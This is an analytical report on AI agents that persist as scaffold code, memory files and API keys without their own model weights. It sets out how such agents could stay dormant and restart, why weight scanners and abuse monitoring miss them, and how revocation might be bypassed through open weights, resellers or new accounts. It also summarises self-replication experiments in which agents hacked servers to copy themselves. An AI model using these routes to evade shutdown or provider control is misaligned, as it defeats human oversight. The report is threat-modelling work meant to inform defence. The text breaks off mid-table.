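# AI agents that persist as code, prompts and memory without model weights

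## The parts of an AI agent and what remains without the weights

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. It carries out the action, checks the result and chooses again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news item about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the core of any such program as a loop that takes input from a user and calls a model, which returns either an answer or a "tool call", meaning a request for an action. The model often runs elsewhere. An agent built on a commercial model usually holds no copy of it, and instead sends text over the internet to the company that runs the model and receives text back.

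Most of an agent can remain after it stops running. Its code, instructions, notes and password for the model company's service can all sit in a public repository, an online folder that keeps a history of every change to its files. These files can't produce a sentence on their own. But if a person or an automatic job restarts the code, and the company still accepts the password, the agent continues from its notes. A search for AI models would miss the folder because it contains no model.

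### Four parts

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and it cannot produce output without them. NVIDIA's documentation page *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* describes a model that has 122 billion of these numbers, called parameters, and uses about 10 billion at a time. The model's developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. It sells access to the models through an inference API, a service that runs a model on its owner's computers and returns the output to callers with a valid key.

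The scaffold is the code and prompts around a model that turn its output into actions. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for every part of the agent that is fixed code or text rather than model output. In its agents, the scaffold consists of a system prompt (standing instructions at the top of every request), the code that recognises and runs tool calls, and the code that extracts a final answer. The paper's results also show roughly how much of an agent's skill can come from the scaffold. In a test of sorting Chinese criminal cases under 191 possible charges, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% after a second AI system rewrote the agent's scaffold several times and left the weights alone. Training the weights then raised it to 70.1%. A good scaffold clearly helps on its own, but the first gain is limited evidence of how much, because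 the new scaffold did much of the sorting with a conventional text classifier.

Memory files are stored text from which an agent recovers its goals, history and unfinished work. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, keeps them as plain text documents in a folder: one for lasting facts and decisions, an optional one about the user, and dated daily notes. A new session loads the long-term file and the notes for today and yesterday. OpenClaw's developers say "there is no hidden state" and that the model retains only what the program saves to disk.

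Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that give the agent access to other services. The important one for restarting an agent is the API key, a secret string that an API provider uses to identify and bill the caller. An agent may also hold credentials for a chat account or a code repository, for example.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, draw the boundary of an agent in much the same place. In their formal model, the lasting agent consists of identity, memory and a "body" of code and prompts, while the model, the host machine and the program that calls the model are replaceable. They use "harness" only for that calling program, whereas "scaffold" covers both it and the agent's own code. They also suggest storing the parts separately, with public code in version control, memory in encrypted backups and secrets in a credential store on the host, which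 avoids the problems that arise when code, memory and keys are all in one public place.

A scaffold-only agent stores its scaffold, memory files and credentials but no model weights. Many harmless agents fit this description, since anyone who runs an agent on a commercial model has the same set of files.

### One cycle of work

Suppose an agent checks a website for broken links. The scaffold starts and reads the memory files, which record that the agent has checked 40 pages and has 60 to go. It adds this text to the system prompt and a list of available tools, attaches the API key, and sends everything to the inference API. The provider checks the key, runs the model on the text, bills the account and returns a reply. The reply contains a tool call to fetch page 41. The scaffold, which is ordinary code, fetches the page, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything again. This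 repeats until a reply contains no tool call. At some point the scaffold writes a line to the memory files, either because its code always does so or because the model's output contained an instruction to do so, and the next session starts from that line.

Real agents differ in detail but follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex sends its requests over ordinary web connections and that the prompt grows as the conversation does. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the scaffold has to keep the text within the context window, which is the most text a model can take in and produce in one call. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, adds that Codex resends the full history on every pass, including the output and error messages of each command. This is inefficient because the total text to process grows roughly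 with the square of the number of passes, but OpenAI does it so that customers who forbid it to store their conversations can still use Codex.

All this resending is necessary because the model keeps no state between calls. Its weights are the same before and after a request, and whatever it worked out during the request is lost unless it appears in the returned text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that Claude's API is stateless by default and that the caller sends the entire conversation each time. The caller can even write the model's earlier replies itself, because the history is just text and the model continues from whatever history it receives.

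One short-lived exception is message threads, a test feature from Anthropic that stores a conversation on Anthropic's side so that the caller sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Anthropic also offers a service called Managed Agents, which runs the whole scaffold on Anthropic's infrastructure. Part of the agent is then stored with Anthropic, so a copy of the customer's own files would not contain all of it.

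An agent without its own model weights persists through its files. The length of the gap between two calls, whether one second or six months, makes no difference to the model's input if the scaffold sends the same text, apart from any dates in it. Dormancy is a period in which the agent's files exist but no model is running them. Reactivation is the restart of a dormant agent, which needs a computer to run the scaffold and a model to respond to it.

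### How small the remainder is

Developers commonly store each parameter of a model in two bytes. For a model of 122 billion parameters this gives

122,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 244,000,000,000 bytes = 244 GB.

On Qwen's hub page, the repository for a model of about 9 billion parameters takes up 19.3 GB, which is reasonably close to the 18 GB predicted by the rule of two bytes per parameter.

Now suppose that an agent's scaffold and memory files come to 100 kB, or 100,000 bytes, which is room for something like 17,000 words of English. Then

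244,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2,440,000,

so the files are about 2.4 million times smaller than the weights. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second the weights would take nearly five and a half hours to copy, and the files less than a hundredth of a second. The README of that same Qwen repository, a page of documentation, is 77.6 kB, so a complete dormant agent could be about as large as the instructions for a model.

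The 100 kB figure is an assumption, and agents that keep long logs will exceed it. But an agent with a thousand times as much text, 100 MB, would still be about 2,400 times smaller than the weights. The weights can also be stored in less space. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied this same 122-billion-parameter model between test servers, and the copy took about 119 GB, close to one byte per parameter. This halves the ratio for a 100 kB agent to 1.2 million, which doesn't change the conclusion.

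*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect because the model is so large, although better hardware and algorithms may change that. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual load on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run models), new processes serving a model, and network scanning as the warning signs for their own experiment. Moving a folder of text to another machine involves no large transfer, and running it against a commercial API puts no load on a local GPU.

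### What weight-scanning inspects

A model hub is a site, such as Hugging Face, that hosts model weights, datasets and code. Weight-scanning means inspecting files on a model hub to identify models or find unsafe model files. Scanners check the files' hashes and formats and search them for dangerous code.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Hugging Face's *MegaQwen-120B / model-00035-of-00142.safetensors* lists one of a model's 142 files. The file is 1.61 GB, so Git, the repository's version-control system, stores a 135-byte text pointer in its place, and the page shows the hash of the real contents. Anyone with a list of known models' hashes can use it to recognise an exact copy without opening the file. Modified copies have different hashes, so each version needs its own entries in the list.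 Unsloth AI's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-GGUF*, for example, holds 1.86 TB of versions of one model, re-encoded at many levels of precision.

File format is a less exact clue, but it still works after the weights are re-encoded. Weights usually come in a few formats, including safetensors, GGUF and the older PyTorch files, and the hub tags repositories by format. A very large file in one of these formats is probably a model, even if nobody has seen that model before.

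The search for dangerous code is meant instead to protect people who download models. By default, PyTorch files use Python's pickle format, which saves an object as instructions that run when the file is loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can import and run other code, so opening a malicious weight file may start an attacker's program. The hub's scanner reads the instructions without executing them, lists what they would import and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the check is not foolproof and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

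Outside companies add their own scanners. JFrog's scanner analyses what the code in a model file would do, because such code is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Protect AI's Guardian, described on another Hugging Face page with the same title, catches exploits in pickle, Keras and some other formats.

These methods have nothing to match in a scaffold-only repository, because it has no huge file, no file in a weight format and no pickled object to unpack. Its text files have hashes, but none of them appear in a list of known models.

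According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub still runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit (each saved change), and a scaffold that contained known malicious code could well trigger a warning. But the scanner checks for signatures of known malware, and a loop that calls an API and a page of notes about unfinished work would not normally match any. The licence and README in the Qwen repository carry a "Safe" label from the hub's scans, and an agent's memory file would most likely get the same label.

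### Checks on the keys and the calls

Secret scanning automatically searches repositories for keys, passwords and tokens. At each push, Hugging Face runs a scanner called TruffleHog on every new or changed file and emails the user if it finds a secret that is confirmed to work. This helps a careless owner, but the key keeps working if nobody reads the account's email.

Zhao and Zhao concede that their safeguards cannot control a detached copy of an agent that has working credentials. They say control has to come from outside, for example through revocation, in which the service that issued a credential cancels it. Finding out how often leaked keys are found and cancelled in time requires measurement.

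Abuse monitoring is a provider's review of accounts, traffic and content for forbidden use of its models. It can catch an agent that is making calls, but a dormant agent makes none, so the provider can see at most an idle API key.

### The threat, and two cases that resemble it

The threat is a dormant scaffold-only agent whose files sit in a public repository and include at least one key that a commercial inference API still accepts. The original owner, a stranger, a scheduled job or another agent must then run the scaffold. If one process left the files there for another to collect, the repository is also a dead drop, meaning a public or shared storage place used for such a handoff. Without a working key, the agent can't operate until somebody supplies a new one.

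Cancelling an API key does not stop an agent that carries its own weights. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and installed a model there along with its scaffold. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread in a chain from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The targets were easy, each with a single planted weakness and no defences, but every finished copy ran its own model and depended on no outside service. Agents running on Claude and GPT models also took part, but they installed Qwen's weights because a model behind an API cannot transfer its own. An agent that runs on Claude can leave its scaffold and memory behind and set up another model, but it cannot copy Claude's weights.

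*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built on the same principle. It ran an openly available model on the machines it took over, with "no reliance on vendor APIs that could be monitored or revoked". In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it reached 20.4 machines on average. "No weights on the disk" is too loose a definition of the threat, because the worm also copied itself to machines too weak to run a model, and those copies sent their queries to infected machines with a GPU. They held no weights, yet no company could have cut off their access to the model by revoking a key. A company could do that to a scaffold-only agent that depends on its commercial API.

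An agent that downloads open weights when it restarts is harder to distinguish from a scaffold-only agent. In a minority of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent fetched the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without being told to, although it could have copied them from the machine it was on. An agent that did this after a dormant period would look just like a scaffold-only agent while dormant, and scanning its repository for weights would find nothing. But cancelling its API keys would not stop it from restarting. It would need a machine with enough GPU memory and disk space, time for a very large download, and a fixed script to do the downloading, because there would be no model to make decisions until the weights arrived. The download would leave a trace, though Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine in the industry.

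The same folder can also switch from one case to the other, because the model a scaffold calls is often set by a line or two in a configuration file. Those lines may name a commercial API, a model on a local machine, or one with the other as a fallback. Anyone who finds such a repository has to read the configuration before deciding that cancelling the API key is enough to stop the agent.

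## Theoretical analysis: what a dormant agent needs in order to restart

A dormant agent can restart only if six conditions hold at once: its files survive, something triggers them, a computer runs the scaffold, an API key works, the provider still serves the model the scaffold is set to use, and the provider does not block the account. Cancelling the API key is therefore only one way to prevent a restart.

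### The six conditions and who can break them

| Condition | Who can break it | What makes that hard |
|---|---|---|
| The files survive | The repository's owner or the hosting site, by deleting them | Other people may already have copies |
| Something triggers a restart | Whoever controls the scheduled job or program that would start the scaffold | Nobody can stop a stranger from downloading the files and starting them by hand |
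| A computer runs the scaffold | The machine's owner or the cloud company that rents it out | Almost any computer will do |
| A key works | The key's owner or the provider that issued it, by revoking it | Somebody has to find the key first |
| The provider still serves the model | The provider, by retiring the model | The scaffold may work with a newer model |
| The provider does not block the account | The provider | A dormant agent produces no traffic to examine |

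The computer is probably the easiest condition to meet, because a scaffold that sends its model calls elsewhere needs no GPU. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes research agents that the lab started on rented virtual machines with a single command. A model provider can also supply the computer. According to *Laidiena piezīmes*, the Latvian edition of OpenAI's release notes, the company began a public test in September 2026 of a service that can run agents on machines it hosts. For an agent that runs there, OpenAI alone could prevent four of the six conditions from being met.

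Revoking a key cancels only that key, while blocking an account stops every key on it. A provider can revoke a key or retire a model while the agent is dormant, but it can't block the account for suspicious calls until the agent makes some. So the first five conditions mostly determine whether the agent restarts, and the sixth determines how long it then runs.

The chance of a restart is the product of the six probabilities, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If every condition has an 80% chance of holding, the result is

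0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

so several weak obstacles together can stop most restarts. But this calculation suits an agent that has to restart unattended. A person who wants the agent back can start it by hand, rent a computer, supply a new key and choose a current model. Only the files and the account block are then left to chance, and with the same numbers the probability rises to 0.8² = 0.64.

### Rogue replication and its relation to dormancy

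Earlier theory mostly deals with agents that are running and spreading. In July 2023 METR, a nonprofit also known as ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it as concerning agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. METR built a benchmark of 12 real-world tasks that cover the main abilities, but it did not test the whole sequence from end to end. It also stated that the framework does not require a model to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control. The framework therefore leaves open whether the copies carry their own weights or call a commercial API, which largely determines who can shut them down.

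METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" put more emphasis on shutdown. According to Air and colleagues, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A dormant scaffold-only agent fits this description only loosely, since it acquires nothing and has no running process to stop.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the shutdown problem as a race. They consider agents that earn money and use it to rent computers for further copies. Such a population persists if

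λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which the agents bring new copies online and λ_takedown is the rate at which other people take copies down. For a dormant agent the left side is zero, unless people or other programs copy the repository. The number of copies can then only fall, but it may fall very slowly, because few people are likely to be looking for an agent that isn't doing anything.

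*Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, points out that current frontier models would have quite a hard time stealing their weights and running elsewhere, while an agent like those built on OpenClaw only has to copy a few text files. Such an agent depends more on outside resources, however. The essay considers an existential threat unlikely and expects harm more like that of computer viruses. These agents may be about as hard to shut down as viruses are.

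Air and colleagues trace how AI companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Both companies can still revoke keys and close accounts, but neither treats the ability to replicate as a reason in itself to hold back a model.

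Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on alignment and prevention but very little on how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework for responding covers containing and neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance.

### A simple model of key survival

Suppose that a share s of leaked keys still works after a year, and that a repository contains n keys whose fates are independent. Each key fails with probability 1 − s, so all of them fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance that at least one still works is

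P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.3 and n = 3, this gives

P = 1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 = 0.657,

or about 0.66. Two extra keys have more than doubled the agent's chance of keeping access to a model.

It is reasonable to assume independence if the three keys come from different providers and each provider looks for and cancels only its own. If instead there is a single 70% chance that somebody finds the repository during the year, and whoever finds it gets all the keys cancelled together, the chance that the agent still has a working key falls back to 0.3, whether it started with three keys or ten.

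Cooperation between providers could lower it much further. Say that each of the three searches separately, each has a 70% chance of finding the repository, and the first to find it alerts the other two. The agent keeps a working key only if all three searches fail:

0.3³ = 0.027.

The repository, the keys and the quality of each search are the same as in the first calculation, but the agent's chance falls from about 66% to under 3%. Each extra key now makes the agent easier to stop, because it gives one more company a reason to search.

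This is the argument for revoking every credential in a repository at once. If someone reports only the one key they found, the agent still has the other two, and by the same formula there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will still work a year after the leak. The revocation has to cover older versions of the files, since a key that the owner has deleted from the current version usually remains readable in the repository's history. It should also cover credentials for other services, such as those for the code repository itself, which an agent could use to update its files.

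The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real share has to come from measurements of leaked keys. The model also leaves out how survival changes over time. If 30% of the remaining keys survived each further year, a single key would have a 9% chance of working after two years, and three independent keys would give about a 25% chance that at least one worked. But real keys are unlikely to fail at a steady rate. Scanners probably catch the easy ones early, and a key that has gone unnoticed for a year may well go unnoticed for another.

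An expiry date removes this uncertainty. Since September 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to set one when they create a project key, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime. With a 90-day limit, s after a year is zero for those keys, whether or not anyone finds them. But the enforced limit applies only to newly created keys, so it does not affect an older key that is already in a public repository.

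### How model retirement limits dormancy

A valid key does not help if the scaffold requests a model that the provider has shut down. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to a retired Claude model fail, with a "not found" error from its main interface. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard API on the shutdown date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* describes shutdown in similar terms, but Google also redirects some old model names to newer models.

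The table uses the dates in the model names for Claude and GPT, and Google's release dates for Gemini.

| Model | Version or release date | Retirement or redirection | Time between | Later calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Fail |
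| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | Fail |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | Fail |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | Under 4 months | Go to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

Most of these models lasted between one and two and a half years. A scaffold that names one exact model can stay dormant for at most that long and still restart, and usually for less, because few agents stop on the day their model comes out. An agent that stops at a random point in a model's 16-month life has eight months left on average. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available ones, unless safety or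 compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Both companies email their warnings to customers actively using the model, so the owner of a forgotten agent might never receive one.

These dates aren't always final. Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services that sell Claude set their own retirement schedules, so a model retired from Anthropic's API may still be available there. Anthropic also preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. OpenAI customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through the company's sales team.

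Changing the model's name in the scaffold often removes the limit, and a scaffold that uses Google's models may not need even that change. In October 2026 Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also offers model names that end in "latest", which it points to newer models from time to time. A scaffold that uses one of these names could restart after a year and get a model that didn't exist when it stopped.

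The history of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how unpredictable the limit can be. In June 2026 Google gave 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date. In September it said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated after all, but limited them to customers who had actively used them before. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, records that requests for 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. The old name kept working for established customers throughout these changes.

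Still, a new model behind an old name can break the scaffold. Releasebot's copy lists several incompatible changes for scaffolds that move from 2.5 Pro, including stricter checks on tool calls and the removal of some settings. Anthropic has made similar changes. Suppose a scaffold calls Claude Opus 4.1 with a non-default "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. After the model is retired, somebody changes the name to Opus 4.8, the replacement Anthropic recommends. The "not found" error goes away, but the newer model rejects the temperature setting, so the agent won't run until somebody deletes that line too.

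This is a few minutes' work for a programmer or another coding agent. The dormant agent can't do it, because it would need a working model to repair the code that calls the model. Its scaffold can recover unaided only if somebody wrote a fallback in advance that still works. Retiring the model is therefore fairly effective at preventing an old scheduled job from restarting the agent, but it does very little to stop a person who wants the agent back.

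An agent restarted on a new model may also behave differently. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends turning on memory and letting Claude search past chats, so that a new model can pick up a user's preferences and style. The advice is for people who use Claude as an assistant, but an agent's memory files can help a new model similarly. Even with those files, the new model may do the work less well or refuse to do it.

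### Is the provider the decisive control?

The provider controls the key, the model and the account, so it may have decisive control over whether a dormant agent restarts. Qu and colleagues' four-level classification of agents gives some support for this. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and means of payment. Qu and colleagues call termination at this level "trivial" because stopping the process or revoking the credentials is enough. A dormant agent with a leaked key belongs at this level, with the key's owner as an unwilling sponsor.

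They are less optimistic about agents that fund themselves, copy themselves and rewrite their own code. They conclude that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence" for these agents, because such an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay its own bills. A dormant agent does neither, but whoever restarts it has three obvious ways to look for a model elsewhere.

The operator could switch to a model with open weights and either run it on their own hardware or buy access from a company that hosts it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that some services already sell the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. In that case there is no account to block, and the original provider cannot intervene. I see no good answer to this objection once somebody has made the switch.

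Before the switch to an open model, though, the provider can still halt the agent by revoking access, unless the scaffold already includes an open model as a fallback. Without one, a person or another agent has to make the switch. The agent may also do worse with the replacement than it did with the commercial model.

Another way is to open a new paid account. A wallet could in principle let an agent pay for this itself, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that buy their own inference, computing and storage out of what they earn. Qu and colleagues give the condition for this to last as

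E[R] ≥ C_op,

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C_op is the cost of running it, including model calls, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The evidence they cite suggests that this is hard but not absurd. One developer reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The maker of another system put its running cost at around a dollar an hour in some configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous work. These are self-reported figures for two different systems, so the apparent profit of $32 means very little. In a test of freelance projects published in 2025, the agent they cite completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, though newer models probably do better.

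A wallet's secret key is also unsafe in a public repository. Anyone with the key controls the money, so the first stranger to read the files could take it all. Some agents avoid this by sealing their keys inside special hardware, but then the repository doesn't contain everything needed for a restart.

A new account is more likely to come from a person with a payment card. The new account gets around the revocation of the old key, but it puts the agent back under a provider's control and gives that provider a payment record for whoever restarted it. If the operator returns to the same provider, the unchanged prompts and memory files may also resemble traffic from the old account. The old model may be unavailable to new accounts, as when Google restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing users.

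The remaining route is a reseller, a company that buys access to models and sells it to its own customers. The agent holds a key from the reseller, and the model's developer may see only the reseller's account, with the agent's calls mixed in with those of other customers. Only the reseller can revoke the key directly, because the developer did not issue it and may not recognise it. A reseller that ignores complaints could keep the agent running for some time, but the developer can demand that it remove the customer and can close the reseller's account if it refuses. Closing the account would cut off the agent, but also the reseller's legitimate customers, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

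## Controlled experiments: copying an agent and changing its model

When a dormant agent restarts, it may have a new model, run on a new machine and exist in several copies. Researchers have studied model changes and copying in separate experiments. Zhao and Zhao come closest to testing a restart, because they stopped agents, moved their files and restarted them with a different model.

### The persistent part of an agent

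Zhao and Zhao write the part of an agent that lasts as

P = (I, M, B).

I is the agent's identity, a stored record of things like its name, relationships and values. M is its memory, which includes the state of any unfinished work. B is its body, which consists of its code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The replaceable part is

E = (R, H, D),

where R is the model (the "reasoner"), H is the harness that calls the model and runs its tools, and D is the host, meaning the machine and its services. Chat accounts and other channels are also replaceable, and the formula for P leaves them out too.

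A repository that holds only I, M and B lacks part of the agent's scaffold, because the body does not include the harness, a program such as Codex or Claude Code. Whoever restarts the agent has to install a harness first, which is a minor obstacle if the harness is a free download.

An agent migrates when one or more of its replaceable parts change. Zhao and Zhao require the identity and body to stay at the same version, while the memory may grow but must descend from the old memory:

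v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), v_B(t+1) = v_B(t), v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1).

Here v is a version, and ≤ means that the later memory continues the earlier one. Suppose an agent has 40 notes when it stops. If it restarts on another model and adds a 41st, it has migrated. If it restarts with an empty notes folder, it keeps its name and code but does not meet the memory condition.

These conditions can't distinguish an original from a duplicate, since two servers holding the same folder would both meet them. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule that only one copy at a time may have the authority to continue. They want people to be able to move an agent safely, so they don't count an unauthorised duplicate as the agent's continuation, even if its memories are identical. This distinction matters much less to a company trying to stop the agent, because an unauthorised duplicate with a working key can do the same things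 as the authorised copy.

### Moving an agent between models

Zhao and Zhao ran their tests on Enoch, their own open-source agent. They took an Enoch agent that was already in use and had its own memory, and moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back while it used Codex. On the laptop, they then replaced Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5. Finally, they switched its chat account from Slack to Telegram. According to their records, the agent kept its identity, its memory, the version of its body and the IDs of 22 past tasks. Twelve replies after the switch carried the Claude model's identifier.

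An established agent's files can therefore pass intact from one company's model to another's. The case is weaker evidence that the agent behaved as before, because the model and the harness changed together and the agent had no unfinished task to resume. Outsiders can check only a redacted summary, because the agent's memory and conversations are private.

Another experiment moved an unfinished task from a laptop to a desktop. On the laptop, GPT-5.6 Sol tidied four records, and the software saved the result with a hash and paused the task. The desktop imported nine files, checked the hash and resumed the task. The model then correctly computed two totals of 28 and an overall total of 56. In a replay without live model calls, the software rejected saved results that were missing or corrupt. Both machines used the same model, so the experiment tests the pause and the move separately from any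 change of model.

A third study combined the two. Its agents moved from Codex to Muse and back to Codex. Codex was set to use GPT-6 Astra, and Muse is a chat service whose underlying model Zhao and Zhao could not identify. Each trial began with a new identity, three whole numbers, a multiplier and a marker for the agent to remember. Codex added the numbers, Muse multiplied the sum and stored a second marker, and Codex then had to recall the result and both markers. For example, with the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and a multiplier of 3, Codex would save 20 and Muse would have to return 60.

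Zhao and Zhao ran five of these round trips and paired each with a control that did the same arithmetic in separate Codex sessions on one machine. All ten runs succeeded on the first attempt, as did an earlier qualification run.

A procedure that works only 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row in about one series out of 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes don't rule out a fairly unreliable procedure. Zhao and Zhao don't claim a success rate, and they exclude an earlier pilot in which an operator had to recover the agent. An operator also passed the requests to Muse and prompted it to continue between trials, which all took place in one conversation. The result is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed unattended.

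In one trial, they also deliberately killed the process that was waiting for Muse, after it had sent its request but before a reply arrived. The saved work was unchanged. A new process sent a request with a different number and finished the task once. The software rejected a reply that carried the old number. Without this check, a late reply could make an agent carry out the same step twice.

However, the interruption came at a convenient moment, and the experiment did not include a crash during an outside action such as sending an email. If an agent stops after sending an email but before recording that it did, the next session will read in its memory files that the email still needs sending. Zhao and Zhao also caution that their tasks were simple requests without tools, so the results may not apply to an agent that was halfway through changing a large codebase.

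### Why the old copy stayed stopped

Before each move, Enoch puts a "fence" on the old copy, a record in that copy's files that bars it from starting again. In the Muse study, Zhao and Zhao tried to start 14 exported copies, and the fence stopped all of them. But the agent's own code checks the fence. Slack and Telegram do not, and a model provider would not unless it added its own check.

This is why their safeguards can't control a detached copy with usable credentials. Zhao and Zhao inferred this from the design and did not test it with a detached copy. It seems right, because whoever holds the copy can remove a check stored in its files. Besides revocation, they name two outside controls, a service that decides which copy has authority and a provider that rejects calls from outdated copies.

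The migration procedure can also leave secrets out of the saved files, in which case the new host supplies the credentials. The experiments therefore show that an agent's state can survive a move, but not that its files alone are enough to restart it.

### Reading notes that another model wrote

A new model may not be able to make good use of memory files even if they are preserved exactly. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this with 48 invented histories. Each history came with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training. One model turned the history into a stored memory, and then the same model or a different one answered the questions from that memory.

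They measured how well a memory transfers with a ratio. Because guessing a random code almost never works, it simplifies to

retained performance = accuracy with inherited memory ÷ accuracy with own memory.

If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly using another model's notes and 50% using notes it wrote itself, it retains 0.8 of its performance with the inherited notes.

Goyal and Ray compared several memory formats in transfers between two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One format was free-text notes of up to 128 KiB, which resemble the plain text files that OpenClaw agents keep. With inherited notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. Before collecting the results, they had planned to test whether notes lose more than five points on average over both directions. The data did not support this. Facts in a fixed format,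 such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, transferred with a change of only 0.04 points.

Goyal and Ray attribute 80% of the notes' shortfall in accuracy to information lost when the first model wrote them. A better reader can't recover that information. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes contained 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's contained 64.5%.

The same problem limited repairs when Goyal and Ray tried to rewrite the inherited notes so that the new model would reach at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. They failed in all 48 cases without the original history, but succeeded in 34 of the 48 in one direction of transfer when they had it. A dormant agent whose repository includes its full logs therefore has a better chance of recovering its past than one that left only summaries. Current commercial models probably write fuller notes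 than these two did, so the losses may be smaller in practice.

A new model might also recall everything and still not keep its predecessor's commitments. According to *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), no earlier work had changed only the model and then measured whether a specific compliance commitment persisted. For instance, if an agent's notes record a promise never to delete a customer's files, a recall test would show whether the new model can recall the promise, but not whether it keeps it.

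### Copies that carry their own weights

Tests of self-replication measure whether an agent can make a working copy of itself, but they differ in what the copy must contain. The copy's contents determine whether anyone could stop it by cancelling an API key.

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, installing a copy on a new computer and persisting there. It does not require a complete copy. Air and colleagues point out that it scores the four abilities separately and never tests them in sequence. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 groups more than half the time when it had ten attempts and needed only one success. This measure is generous, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success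 in ten.

Success on these tasks has risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The benchmark includes buying computing from a cloud company and passing the identity checks of financial services. Both skills could help a scaffold-only agent that has lost its computer or its account, but the ability to obtain weights would not matter to it. AISI thought self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that time. The models in these tests are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

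Air and colleagues set a stricter standard in the experiment with deliberately vulnerable servers. They told the agent to copy a model and its harness to the target machine and counted a run as a success when the installed model answered requests. The rates in this table exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | All runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
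|---|---|---|---|---|---|
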